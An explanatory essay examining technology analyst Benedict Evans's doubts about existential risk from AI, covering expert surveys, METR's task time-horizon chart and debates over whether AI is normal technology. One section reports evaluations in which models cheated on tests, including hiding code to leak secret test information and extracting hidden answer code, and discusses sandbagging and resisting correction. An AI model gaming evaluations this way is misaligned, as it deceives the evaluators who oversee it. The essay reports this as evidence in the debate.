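# Benedict Evans's skepticism about existential risk from AI

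## Who Benedict Evans is and what he has said about AI risk

Benedict Evans is an independent technology analyst who doubts that artificial intelligence threatens human survival. He regards AI as the biggest change in the technology industry since the smartphone, and he expects it to become ordinary software that people stop noticing, as earlier waves of automation did. His main statement on the danger is his 4 May 2024 essay, "Ways to think about AGI". His other writing on AI is mostly about products, companies and markets, and it rarely mentions extinction.

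Evans started his career at an investment bank in the spring of 1999, near the top of the dot-com bubble, according to *15 February 2026*, an issue of his weekly newsletter (Evans, 2026). He was an equity analyst there and focused on telecoms. He then worked in strategy and business development at the mobile operator Orange, the British broadcaster Channel 4 and NBC Universal, according to *Benedict Evans*, a short biography from the Computer History Museum. In 2014 he joined the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) as a partner and in-house analyst. He left in 2020, according to the introduction to Stratechery's *An Interview with Benedict Evans About AI and Software* (2026), though Evans himself gives the year as 2019.

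He now works for himself from New York. His site gives the newsletter's readership as "over 150,000" in one place and "close to 200,000" in another. His *Presentations* page has slide decks going back to 2013, and he has presented to companies including Alphabet, Amazon, Swiss Re and Vodafone. He told Stratechery in February 2026 that he had gone from one big deck a year to two "because stuff is changing so fast". The people who pay for this work want to know what a new technology will do to their business, which is probably why he seldom writes about anything larger. In the February newsletter, he commented on a Bloomberg report about a16z's influence in the Trump administration, writing that he mostly agrees with the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, about AI and crypto, and that he would say no more.

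### What people who fear extinction claim

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. In *Unbundling AI* (2023), Evans explained that this kind of machine learning turns a logic problem into a statistics problem. The model learns patterns from the text, so people don't have to write a rule for each possible question.

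Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means software that matches people at most mental tasks, though Evans believes the term has no settled meaning. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at nearly every mental task. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reduced the outlook behind much of the current alarm to three claims. First, within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, which will dramatically speed up progress. Second, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans at almost every mental task. Third, those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, whereas electricity and the internet took decades. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter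 if there's an intelligence explosion?*, credits I. J. Good with the old idea behind this feedback loop, that the smarter AI gets, the faster it can make itself smarter.

These three claims don't by themselves imply that anyone dies, and some people who accept them all look forward to the result. The fear depends on a further premise, that if nobody knows how to give such a system goals that reliably match people's, and the system is much more capable than the people trying to correct it, humanity may not get to undo a mistake. This worry was respectable well before Evans wrote his essay. In 2023 the chief executives of the three leading AI laboratories signed a one-sentence statement, reprinted in *AI #14: A Very Good Sentence*, ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

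Evans, like many others, calls people who hold this view "doomers". The word often sounds dismissive. A September 2026 column in Slow Boring, an American politics newsletter, objected that optimists apply it to everyone with safety concerns and then wonder why those people don't act as if the world were doomed.

### From washing machines to ChatGPT

In June 2016, eight years before the 2024 essay, Evans wrote in *AI, Apple and Google* that "we do not have HAL 9000", the thinking computer in the film *2001*, and that nobody had a good theory of what a system close to human intelligence would be. Such a system might need only more of the techniques engineers already had, or it might need something else. He added that human intelligence might be no more than "a bunch of IF statements" at very large scale, a more open position than one might expect from a skeptic.

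Two years later, in *Ways to think about machine learning*, Evans (2018) compared machine learning to washing machines, an image he would go on using. He wrote that with every wave of automation, people imagine they are building something humanlike. In the 1920s and 30s they pictured steel men walking around factories with hammers, and in the 1950s humanoid robots in the kitchen. But, he wrote, "We didn't get robot servants - we got washing machines." A washing machine does its one job well without understanding what clothes are. He expected machine learning to end up inside nearly every product, "and no-one will care". He said it was not going to create HAL 9000, though he softened this by adding in a parenthesis that very few people in the field expected that any time soon.

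By April 2019 Evans had dropped the parenthesis. In *Notes on AI Bias*, he argued that the term "artificial intelligence" gives people the false impression that the field is on a path to HAL 9000 or Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films, and so towards something that actually understands. "We aren't," he wrote, and he said that dogs were much more intelligent than any machine learning.

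In *ChatGPT and the Imagenet moment*, published two weeks after ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, Evans (2022) asked what the model might be good for. He had asked it for his own biography, and it produced one in which he still worked at a16z, had once worked at Bain, had founded a company and had written some books. He had left a16z, and the other claims were false. He noted that the answer was still a very accurate picture of the kind of thing that biographies of people like him contain. He compared the model to a ten-year-old who has read every book in the library and repeats them back a little garbled. The essay covers the model's errors and uses and does not discuss danger to humanity.

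In October 2023, five months after the laboratory chiefs had signed the extinction statement, Evans placed the AGI argument "in one corner (now mostly ignored by everyone else)". But his estimate of the technology had risen. In 2018 he had thought that a computer looking through photographs might match a ten-year-old, or perhaps a fifteen-year-old, but "might never get to the intern". Now he described ChatGPT as an intern who could write a first draft that somebody would have to check, and as "in some senses a reasoning engine". This comparison shouldn't be given too much weight, since he had always used "infinite interns" as a metaphor for volume. Still, drafting text from a request is much closer to an intern's job than sorting pictures is.

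### "Ways to think about AGI"

Seven months later, Evans wrote an essay on the neglected topic. LLMs had taken off, and serious AI scientists who used to think AGI was decades away were now suggesting that it might be much closer. Some people were calling for urgent government action. Evans had also heard Mark Zuckerberg talk about Llama 3, Meta's new model, and describe general intelligence as something that would arrive in stages.

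Evans begins *Ways to think about AGI* with "A Logic Named Joe", a science fiction story his grandfather published in 1946 under the name Murray Leinster. In the story, every household has a computer, called a logic, on a global network that handles banking, newspapers and video calls. One logic, Joe, starts giving helpful answers to any request from anyone on the network, including how to make an undetectable poison and how best to rob a bank. People panic until they work out what to unplug.

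Evans uses the story to show that the worry is as old as the computer, then describes the waves of excitement and disappointment since 1946. The story also suits his outlook in a way he doesn't state. Joe doesn't intend to harm anyone. The danger comes from what people will do with the answers, and it ends when somebody unplugs the machine. Those who fear extinction have in mind a different machine, which has its own aims and doesn't let people switch it off.

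In the body of the essay, Evans argues that the experts do not know whether AGI is near, with comparisons to the Apollo program and to Anselm's proof of God, and that a ban could not hold for long in any case. He ends by saying that, by default, AI will follow its predecessors and become "'just' more software and more automation". He expects pain on the way, and cites the UK's Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the conviction of hundreds of innocent branch managers, as a reminder that ruining lives does not take AGI. "LLMs will produce more pain and more scandals, but life will go on," he writes. The last sentence is "At least, that's the answer I prefer myself." A few paragraphs earlier he had asked readers which thought experiment they preferred and, given that they could not know, "do you worry, or shrug?" He presents his conclusion as a default expectation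 and a personal leaning, not as a finding.

He concedes a good deal. He knows of no reason why AGI cannot exist, since it "doesn't appear to violate any law of physics". He says LLMs "do seem to be getting close", and when he asks whether they will get there, he answers "Maybe, yes!" He treats the past mistakes of leading scientists as a reason to hesitate, not as proof that they are wrong now. Some of the alarm, he thinks, comes from companies that want to shut out competitors, but "plenty of it is sincere". He describes the problem as one of choosing an attitude to "risks that are real but unknown". In 2019 he had flatly denied that machine learning was on the road to anything like HAL, but five years later he held that nobody could tell.

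He also separates the risk of extinction from the everyday harms of AI. He writes that the fear that an AGI might want to destroy or control humanity, or keep people as pets, is "quite independent of more quotidian concerns" such as bias, deepfakes, government face recognition and the other ways "people will abuse AI or just screw up with it". He had divided harms into the same two categories, screwing up and abuse, in 2019. *Notes on AI Bias* is mostly about the first. It describes a project to detect skin cancer that sometimes detected rulers instead, because dermatologists tend to include a ruler when they photograph a cancer. It also describes Amazon's attempt to build a résumé-screening system, which favored men even when the résumé didn't indicate the applicant's sex.

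Evans discussed abuse most fully in *Face recognition and AI ethics*, an essay from September of that year. He used China's surveillance of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang as the example that everyone agrees is bad, and looked at Megvii, which sold monitoring systems to 106 Chinese cities. He compared the new worries about face recognition with worries about databases in the 1970s, but did not use the comparison to dismiss them. He thought company ethics boards were necessary but not sufficient, and that binding regulation would work better if it targeted particular uses rather than face recognition as a whole.

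In both essays people are at fault, whether a contractor that sells software it does not understand or a state that wants to watch a minority. A machine that acts against people on its own fits neither category, so it is reasonable to treat it as a separate question. But the distinction is less clear than Evans suggests. Many of those who fear extinction describe a screw-up, in which well-meaning engineers train a system and it ends up with goals they did not intend. Evans touches on this problem in *Notes on AI Bias*, where he likens machine learning to dog training, with the catch that "you're never totally sure what you trained the dog to do".

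### Since 2024

When the host of the Knowledge Project podcast asked Evans in 2025 for his most controversial take on AI, he said he was "a centrist", according to the transcript, Farnam Street's *Benedict Evans*. He thinks AI matters more than anything else in technology since 2007, but is "only the biggest thing since the iPhone". Others compare it to computing as a whole, electricity, the industrial revolution or "transhumanism or something". His base case is that AI is another platform shift, his term for the change every 10 to 15 years in what the industry builds on, and that in ten years "it'll just be software". He is a centrist about how much AI will change the economy, and the range of views he describes does not include extinction. In *AI Eats the World*, a podcast for his former firm that December, Evans and Torenberg (2025) also discussed whether AI is a platform shift or something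 closer to electricity.

In February 2026 an essay by the developer Matt Shumer went viral, claiming that everything had changed since the autumn. Evans told his subscribers to read it "not to agree, but to see the psychology". The essay reminded him of 1999, when people said that the internet already worked and doubters should let go of their reservations. He granted that the models were a step change for software engineers, but complained that they still made up numbers.

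His spring deck, *AI eats the world* (Evans, 2026), followed in May and has nearly 80 slides. On one, he offers two answers to any question about AI: "No-one knows", and "What happened the last time that everything changed?" On another, he advises the reader to "presume radical uncertainty". No slide deals with human extinction. The phrase "existential threat" occurs once, referring to a threat to a company outside the technology industry.

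The day after publishing the deck, Evans went on Lenny's Podcast. He repeated a reader's joke that the deck was "80 slides of saying we don't know" and called it "kind of true", according to Podcast Digest's *The most rational take on AI you'll hear this year* (2026). He also said he was interested in what Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expected of the models over the next six to twelve months, but not in Amodei's theories of labor. The show notes, reprinted in Market News' *A rational conversation on where AI is actually going*, list an explanation of "why things will probably be okay", though the accompanying advice is about careers.

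In September 2026, the news was full of talk of catastrophe. On the 8th, Borretti (2026) explained in *The Education of a Doomer* a move from general optimism about AI to extreme concern. By the 20th, Robbins (2026) was complaining in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* that elites had become obsessed with the end of the world while most people had bigger problems. Evans's essay that month, *AI, tools and transformation* (2026), came out on the 3rd and was about office software. He argued that most people are not tool-builders, so cheap code will not by itself change how companies work. He gave the example of a good divorce lawyer, who thinks about cases and clients, not about what better legal software might do. In November he released a new deck, "AI Questions", and presented it at Slush, a startup conference in Helsinki.

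As far as is known, Evans has not commented on the September warnings in his newsletter, on podcasts or on social media, nor has he revised his 2024 essay. His silence on the warnings could mean that he thinks the alarm is overblown, or only that his clients ask him about other things. His view of where AI will end up has hardly changed since he wrote about washing machines in 2018, though he now grants that AI might one day think.

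## The argument that nobody knows

Evans's first reason for doubting the alarm is that nobody can judge the danger. Some AI scientists think LLMs could grow into AGI, while others think AGI needs more breakthroughs, and nobody knows how many or what they would be. For every expert who thinks AGI might be close, Evans writes, "there's another who doesn't", and all of them would admit that they don't know.

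Evans argues that experts don't know whether LLMs will lead to AGI because they have no theory to go on. Nobody can explain what general intelligence is, why people seem to have more of it than dogs, or how people and dogs differ from crows and octopuses. Nobody knows why LLMs work as well as they do or how much better they can get. Engineers understand the small parts, such as tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, but not the system that those parts make up. So an expert's guess is "an intuitive and instinctive assessment, not a scientific one".

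A guess about the danger is even weaker, because it also depends on what kind of AGI emerges. Evans imagines one 100 times more intelligent than a person, one much faster but no smarter, and one hugely useful but no smarter than a dog. He borrows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's thought that even if the universe has a purpose people could discover, that purpose needn't be interesting.

If Evans is right about this, nobody should be confident that AI will or won't destroy humanity, and the argument doesn't support a low estimate of the risk over a high one.

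### Averaging the experts

Evans thinks that surveying many experts who disagree and averaging their answers achieves nothing. He says a representative survey of theologians would not establish the nature of God, and he compares such averaging to bundling sub-prime mortgages into AAA bonds. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled thousands of home loans to people with poor credit and sold claims on the pool. Rating agencies gave the safest claims their top grade, AAA, assuming that borrowers would mostly default for unrelated reasons. Then house prices fell across the United States and borrowers defaulted at the same time.

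The statistics of the two cases are similar. Suppose that n experts estimate the same quantity, that each one's error has variance σ², and that any two experts' errors have correlation ρ. If ρ is 0, their mistakes have nothing to do with each other, and if it is 1, they all make the same mistake. The variance of their average is the sum of n variances and n(n−1) covariances, divided by n²:

[nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n]

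If the experts' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), averaging a thousand estimates reduces the variance to a thousandth of a single expert's. With ρ = 0.5, the fraction that remains is 0.5 + 0.5/1,000, or 0.5005, and adding more experts will never bring it below half. The thousand experts then give about as much precision as two independent ones. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, but AI researchers read the same papers and study the same models, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

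Evans is therefore right that averaging does not remove an error the experts share. But a survey can still give a good estimate of what experts believe, even if those beliefs are wrong. Someone can also report an average of 5% without claiming to be certain of it. Treating that 5% as a measured property of the world would be a closer parallel to the AAA rating.

The newest large survey of AI researchers with published results on extinction dates from 2023. AI Impacts, a research group, invited people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 answered. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The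 mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. Every respondent who finished the survey also answered a second question about similar outcomes. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that, of four wordings across the survey, one produced a median of 10% and the others 5%. The group ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 it still listed those results as coming soon.

Only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited took part in the survey, so the respondents may not represent the field. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions took the doomers' perspective for granted. It is hard to know whether the mix of respondents raised or lowered the result, but it can matter greatly. The audience at a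 public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the event began.

Another survey asked AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Only about 3% named existential risk, and it was not among the top ten concerns, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The two results are compatible, since a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something more likely or more immediate.

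*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 question. The formula applies even more strongly here, because the models learned from overlapping collections of text, presumably including text about what AI researchers think. Their agreement therefore adds very little to what people had already written.

### The rocket and the moon

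Evans's favorite analogy for what is missing is the Apollo program. NASA's engineers had theories of gravity and of rockets. They knew why the rocket didn't explode, what would happen if they made it 25% bigger, and how far away the moon was. Isaac Newton, given the weight, thrust and fuel of the Saturn rocket, could in principle have worked out whether it would reach the moon. Nobody knows how big LLMs can get or how far they have to go.

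Evans considers the reply that theory can come later, as Newton came after Galileo. He accepts that people can see AI improving, but not that this tells them when it will match humans. He writes that "we can't plot people and ChatGPT on a chart" and draw a line to show when one will reach the other.

Ten months later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a chart that puts people and models on the same scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, a model that can use tools and work through many steps, and runs each task six times. The agent succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits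 an S-shaped curve to the results. The model's "time horizon" is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though it usually finishes them several times faster.

In early 2025 the best public model had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. GPT-5, released that August, reached two hours and 17 minutes. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the best horizon at the end of the year would be around 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March this looked much too low to her. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. In November, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now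 Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cited a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time was now about 3.6 months.

These numbers are much less exact than they look. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, METR (2026) increased its number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for such uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the rate of growth is better established than the length of the horizons.

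A more basic problem with the scale, which helps Evans, is that equal steps on it don't represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has a vertical axis on which each step up means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. Without such an axis, it isn't clear what a straight line on the chart means.

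METR's original tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, the best designs had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with two companies' internal figures on the research tasks their staff actually give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

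So Evans was wrong that nobody could put people and ChatGPT on one chart, but METR's chart does not show how far away AGI is. METR (2026) notes a good argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, since it could do a task of any length that people can. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate eventually passes any finite length but never becomes infinite. To reach AGI in this sense, the doubling would have to speed up, and there is little data on how sharply it might. Nobody knows what horizon, if any, would make a system too capable for people to control.

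### Defining the danger into existence

Evans also argues that AGI is a thought experiment, and that people can build the danger into it without noticing. They define AGI as, in effect, a new life form equal to people in every way. They then assume that more computing power would make it far more intelligent, that there is plenty of spare computing power, and that AGI could immediately break out of any controls. Evans writes that this "sounds dangerous, but really, you've just begged the question", meaning that the premises already contain the conclusion.

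He compares this to the proof of God's existence by Anselm, an eleventh-century monk. Anselm defined God as the being than which nothing greater can be conceived. If this being existed only in people's minds, one could conceive of something greater, the same being existing in reality, which contradicts the definition. So God must exist in reality. Gaunilo, another monk, objected that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island. Most philosophers now think the proof fails, though they still argue about where. Evans's point is that defining what something would be like doesn't show that it exists.

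This is a fair objection to anyone who argues from the word "superintelligence" alone. But the case for existential risk doesn't need a definition of AGI, because it can be made in terms of capabilities and goals. A system would be dangerous if it was more capable than its overseers, had goals they did not intend and could resist correction, whether or not it had emotions or anyone called it AGI. Any of those conditions might not hold, and it takes evidence to find out. METR's chart is evidence on the first, though only for some kinds of work.

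Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this way in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they start, as Evans does, from how little anyone knows about AI. They say that engineers grow a modern AI system rather than design it piece by piece. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and nobody can look at the numbers and tell what the system will end up pursuing. Nobody can therefore check that its goals leave room for people, so they conclude that it is reckless to build one far more capable than its makers.

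Evans partly concedes this, admitting that his analogy is flawed because a failed Apollo mission could not have ended humanity. He then quotes a 1934 novel by P. G. Wodehouse, whose narrator has read about scientists trying to split the atom without "the foggiest as to what will happen if they do". The narrator adds that a chap would feel pretty silly if the house went up in smoke.

But Yudkowsky and Soares go beyond calling it reckless to build superintelligence. They claim that if anyone builds it with anything like present methods, everyone will die. Ignorance alone can't establish that, so they also need the claim that nearly all the goals training might produce would leave no place for humanity if a superintelligence pursued them. Evans's complaint about reasoning from first principles has force here, since nobody has a superintelligence to examine.

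### Can anything count against it?

Evans argues that the case for existential risk lacks support. He comes close to calling it unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation could contradict it, when he says of arguments with a strong internal logic that "you cannot create knowledge like that". But he never calls it that, and an argument that lacks support could still be refutable.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the stronger charge that Yudkowsky and Soares offer vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies, when a book with such a title ought to be full of evidence. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they begin by noting that their critics say the company's efforts will destroy the world. They have an obvious interest in the answer, though that doesn't make them wrong.

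One reply is that optimistic predictions are just as hard to test. If optimists and pessimists expect the same events until superintelligence arrives, no earlier observation can show which side is right. A claim that is hard to test may still be true, but great confidence in it seems suspicious. That is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, but much less of one for a researcher who puts the risk at 5%.

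However, the two sides' predictions differ in some respects. People who worry about AI's goals have long predicted that a system trained to get high scores will learn to get them in ways its makers did not want. If models had still done what people meant as they became more capable, that would have been evidence against the worry.

In 2025, METR looked for predicted misbehavior in GPT-5 before its release, using AI to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review found many cases of cheating. It also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, a more worrying behavior that a model might use to hide its capabilities.

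In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a strategy the task did not allow. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR cautions that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report.

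The cheating is evidence that training can produce behavior that developers did not ask for, but that behavior is far from causing extinction. A model that finds the answer key gets a better score on one task. Neither evaluation found a model pursuing an aim of its own from one task to the next or trying to stop people from correcting it. The cheating did, however, make METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon unreliable, because the result depended heavily on how METR treated the runs in which the model had cheated.

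## The argument that AI will become ordinary software

If theory can't predict where AI is heading, the obvious alternative is to look at how earlier technologies turned out. In *Ways to think about AGI*, Evans writes that people have grown excited about thinking machines every few decades since 1946. Each time progress slowed, researchers realized they needed more breakthroughs, and interest and money dried up in an "AI winter." He quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as claiming in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away.

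Some of the work from those waves succeeded, and as soon as it did, people stopped calling it AI and called it just software. Evans repeats an old joke that "AI" means anything computers can't do yet. Calculators do superhuman arithmetic and databases have superhuman memory, but neither can do anything else. He suspects the same will happen with the term AGI, and that people will say some future version of ChatGPT isn't AGI either.

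The joke is partly about words, and a new name doesn't change what a program can do. Its more substantial point is that people have repeatedly mistaken one impressive skill for general intelligence. That mistake is harder to make about LLMs. They may still lack something important, but they aren't narrow like a calculator, since a single model can draft a contract, debug a program and explain a tax form.

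### The fifth platform shift

Evans's May 2026 deck presents generative AI as the fifth technology platform, after mainframes, PCs, the web and smartphones. In his account, when a new platform arrives, investment and new companies move to it, and the companies that controlled the old one lose their dominance. Microsoft's Windows ran most of the world's computers, but smartphones made that irrelevant. According to Evans, the four biggest spenders on AI data centers planned about $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, compared with roughly $300 billion for the whole global telecoms industry.

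The effects on everyone else vary. Otis launched an automatic elevator in 1950, and buttons replaced elevator attendants. Accounting remained a substantial profession after spreadsheets arrived. Barcodes and automated stock control let American supermarkets carry five times as many products. One slide, addressed to 25-year-olds, says that all five platforms were exciting and looked totally different from what came before.

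His main evidence that AI fits the pattern is how people use it. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, but only 5% of them paid. At least 80% sent fewer than 1,000 messages in the whole of 2025, or under three a day. Evans had noticed this a year earlier in *GenAI's adoption puzzle*, where he put daily users of chatbots at between 5% and 15% of people and said at least twice as many knew how to use one but found a reason to only once a week. By August, Evans (2025) was writing that such a person is "not really a user at all". In *How will OpenAI compete?*, excerpted by Willison (2026), he wrote that for these people AI "hasn't changed their life".

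AI has spread fast, though, measured by how many people have tried it. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* extrapolated from earlier technologies and estimated that one released in 2022 would typically take around ten years to be adopted. ChatGPT took just under two years to reach 10% of the US population weekly, and about six months more to reach 30%. Evans thinks the comparison is skewed, because ChatGPT is a website and nobody had to buy a thousand-dollar device or wait for broadband. That's fair, but it also means the next improvement can reach hundreds of millions of people overnight.

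Evans offers several explanations for the shallow use. People may need time to form habits, the right product may not exist yet, or most people may end up using AI inside other software. All of these explanations concern customers. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe every Sunday provides very little evidence about what the model could do with a harder task. OpenAI similarly describes a "capability gap" between what models can do and what people do with them. Evans reads this as an excuse for a weak product. It may be one, but the gap could still be real.

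### Databases, cars and Luddites

Evans compares worries about AI with particular earlier worries, and the choice of comparison matters. People often dismiss fears about AI more broadly, by saying that every new technology causes a panic.

His favorite comparison is with databases. In *Face recognition and AI ethics*, Evans recalls that in the 1970s and early 1980s people worried about what would happen if databases didn't work, and what would happen if they did. Both worries were reasonable. He describes how, some forty years after databases were new, a fault at Hertz reported rental cars as stolen and police arrested customers. In *Notes on AI Bias*, Evans predicts that machine learning will cause roughly the same kinds of problems as before, and that people will be able to find and fix them about as well. In *AI and problems of scale*, published in April 2024, a month before his essay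 on AGI, he finds "some panic" in the old books about the threat from databases, but says some of their arguments "were entirely correct and remain concerns today".

In *Regulating technology*, Evans compares regulating technology to regulating cars. He points out that "cars" covers many separate problems, such as safety, emissions, parking and getaway drivers, and that each needs a different solution from different people. Seatbelts took 75 years to become compulsory. He uses the phrase "moral panic" in the essay, but about the rush to break up big technology companies. Evans repeated the car comparison in a later essay, and Pixel Envy's *Pants on Fire*, in a reply also about regulation, called it "apt, though bungled", since early cars killed a lot of people.

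The 2024 essay adds the Post Office scandal and the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Evans uses both as examples of real suffering caused by automation.

In these essays, Evans compares fears of error, misuse and lost work with earlier fears, many of which he takes seriously. He likens the case for extinction to medieval theology, and the expectation of AGI to the hopes of Minsky's generation. He doesn't say that the fear of extinction is another moral panic, and the closest he comes is his grandfather's story, in which people panic until they find the plug. He also doesn't argue that people needn't fear superintelligence because they once feared databases.

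### What a good record can show

Evans also limits the historical argument himself. He says that one of the most basic fallacies in predicting technology is to conclude that because people were wrong about one thing before, they must be wrong about another now. He thinks past errors only "tell us to hesitate". If he is right, Minsky's forecast is a reason to distrust confident dates for AGI, but not to expect that AGI won't come.

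Seven years earlier, in *Not even wrong*, Evans had proposed a better test, which is to ask whether engineers know what to do next. He complains that people dismiss inventions as toys and that enthusiasts reply that everything looked like a toy once. Both statements can be true, and neither predicts anything. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 carried one person a few hundred meters, but anyone could see how to improve it, with metal instead of wood and with more and bigger engines. Car phones of the 1940s had no such path because they needed computers that didn't exist. Rocket packs never had one either. A pack in 1960 flew for 21 seconds, and sixty years of work have raised that to only about 30, because more fuel makes the pack heavier.

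By this test, "what happened the last time that everything changed?" is a weak guide, and it is better to ask whether LLMs are more like the plane or the rocket pack. Nobody has a theory that settles this, but the length of the tasks that METR finds AI can complete has doubled repeatedly since 2019, which makes LLMs look less like the rocket pack. In 2017 Evans said that if general AI existed, nobody would call it a toy and it would be more likely to think that we were one, but he thought it was "at best" a few decades away.

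There is a further difficulty, known as the reference-class problem. To predict a new case from old ones, one has to decide which old cases are similar enough to count, and the answer can depend almost entirely on that choice. Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple illustration. Suppose that n earlier cases all turned out harmless, and that before looking at them one considered every possible rate of disaster equally likely. The probability that the next case is a disaster is then

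1 / (n + 2)

With the four platforms before generative AI, this comes to 1/6, or about 17%. With a hundred harmless inventions, it is 1/102, or about 1%. Four good outcomes prove little, and the answer changes by a factor of 17 depending on what one counts. Neither number is a sensible estimate of the risk from AI. The figure would be much higher if the reference class were species that met a much more capable competitor. The record is also biased, because people can only look back on a history in which humanity survived.

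The Frailest Thing's *How (Not) to Learn From the History of Technology*, written in reply to a different optimist, also asks how anyone knows that earlier technologies turned out to be benign, and whether "mere survival" is the standard. Sometimes the early critics were right, and people stopped minding the harms they had warned about.

Unlike the earlier platforms, AI may be able to do research on its own successor, and this is the most relevant difference between them. It is partly a matter of degree, since engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. But a smartphone never proposed an idea for the next smartphone, tested it and wrote up the result. If AI can do that, the next version will arrive sooner and do more of the work on the one after it. Evans's own writing allows for a difference like this in *AI and problems of scale*, where he says that "a change in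 scale can itself be a change in principle". He was talking about surveillance, but the point applies at least as well here.

### Normal technology and its critics

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have worked out a view similar to Evans's in much more detail. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because institutions adopt new tools slowly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario "AI 2027", wrote the fullest reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor at length and answers them thesis by thesis.

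Narayanan and Kapoor begin their case for slow adoption with about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most still use simple statistical methods that are decades old. Safety is a major reason, because nobody can foresee everything a complicated model will do in practice. One tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Like Evans, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people's use of AI is shallow. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

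The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users, rather than hospital committees, set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their institution having any say, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Developers can also be bold. When Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began calling itself "MechaHitler", its developer took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it for facts.

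These surveys don't fully answer the objection, since a doctor who consults ChatGPT once a month counts as a user. The reply is much stronger on who needs to adopt AI for the danger to arise. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the crucial users are the AI laboratories, followed by the government and the military. Evans explained in September 2026 that an ordinary company changes slowly because a new tool may affect 500 people in five departments and require an 18-month sales process. A laboratory that wants its researchers to use its newest model has to do almost none of this. It can use a system that no customer has seen, so slow adoption by customers doesn't limit what its internal systems can do.

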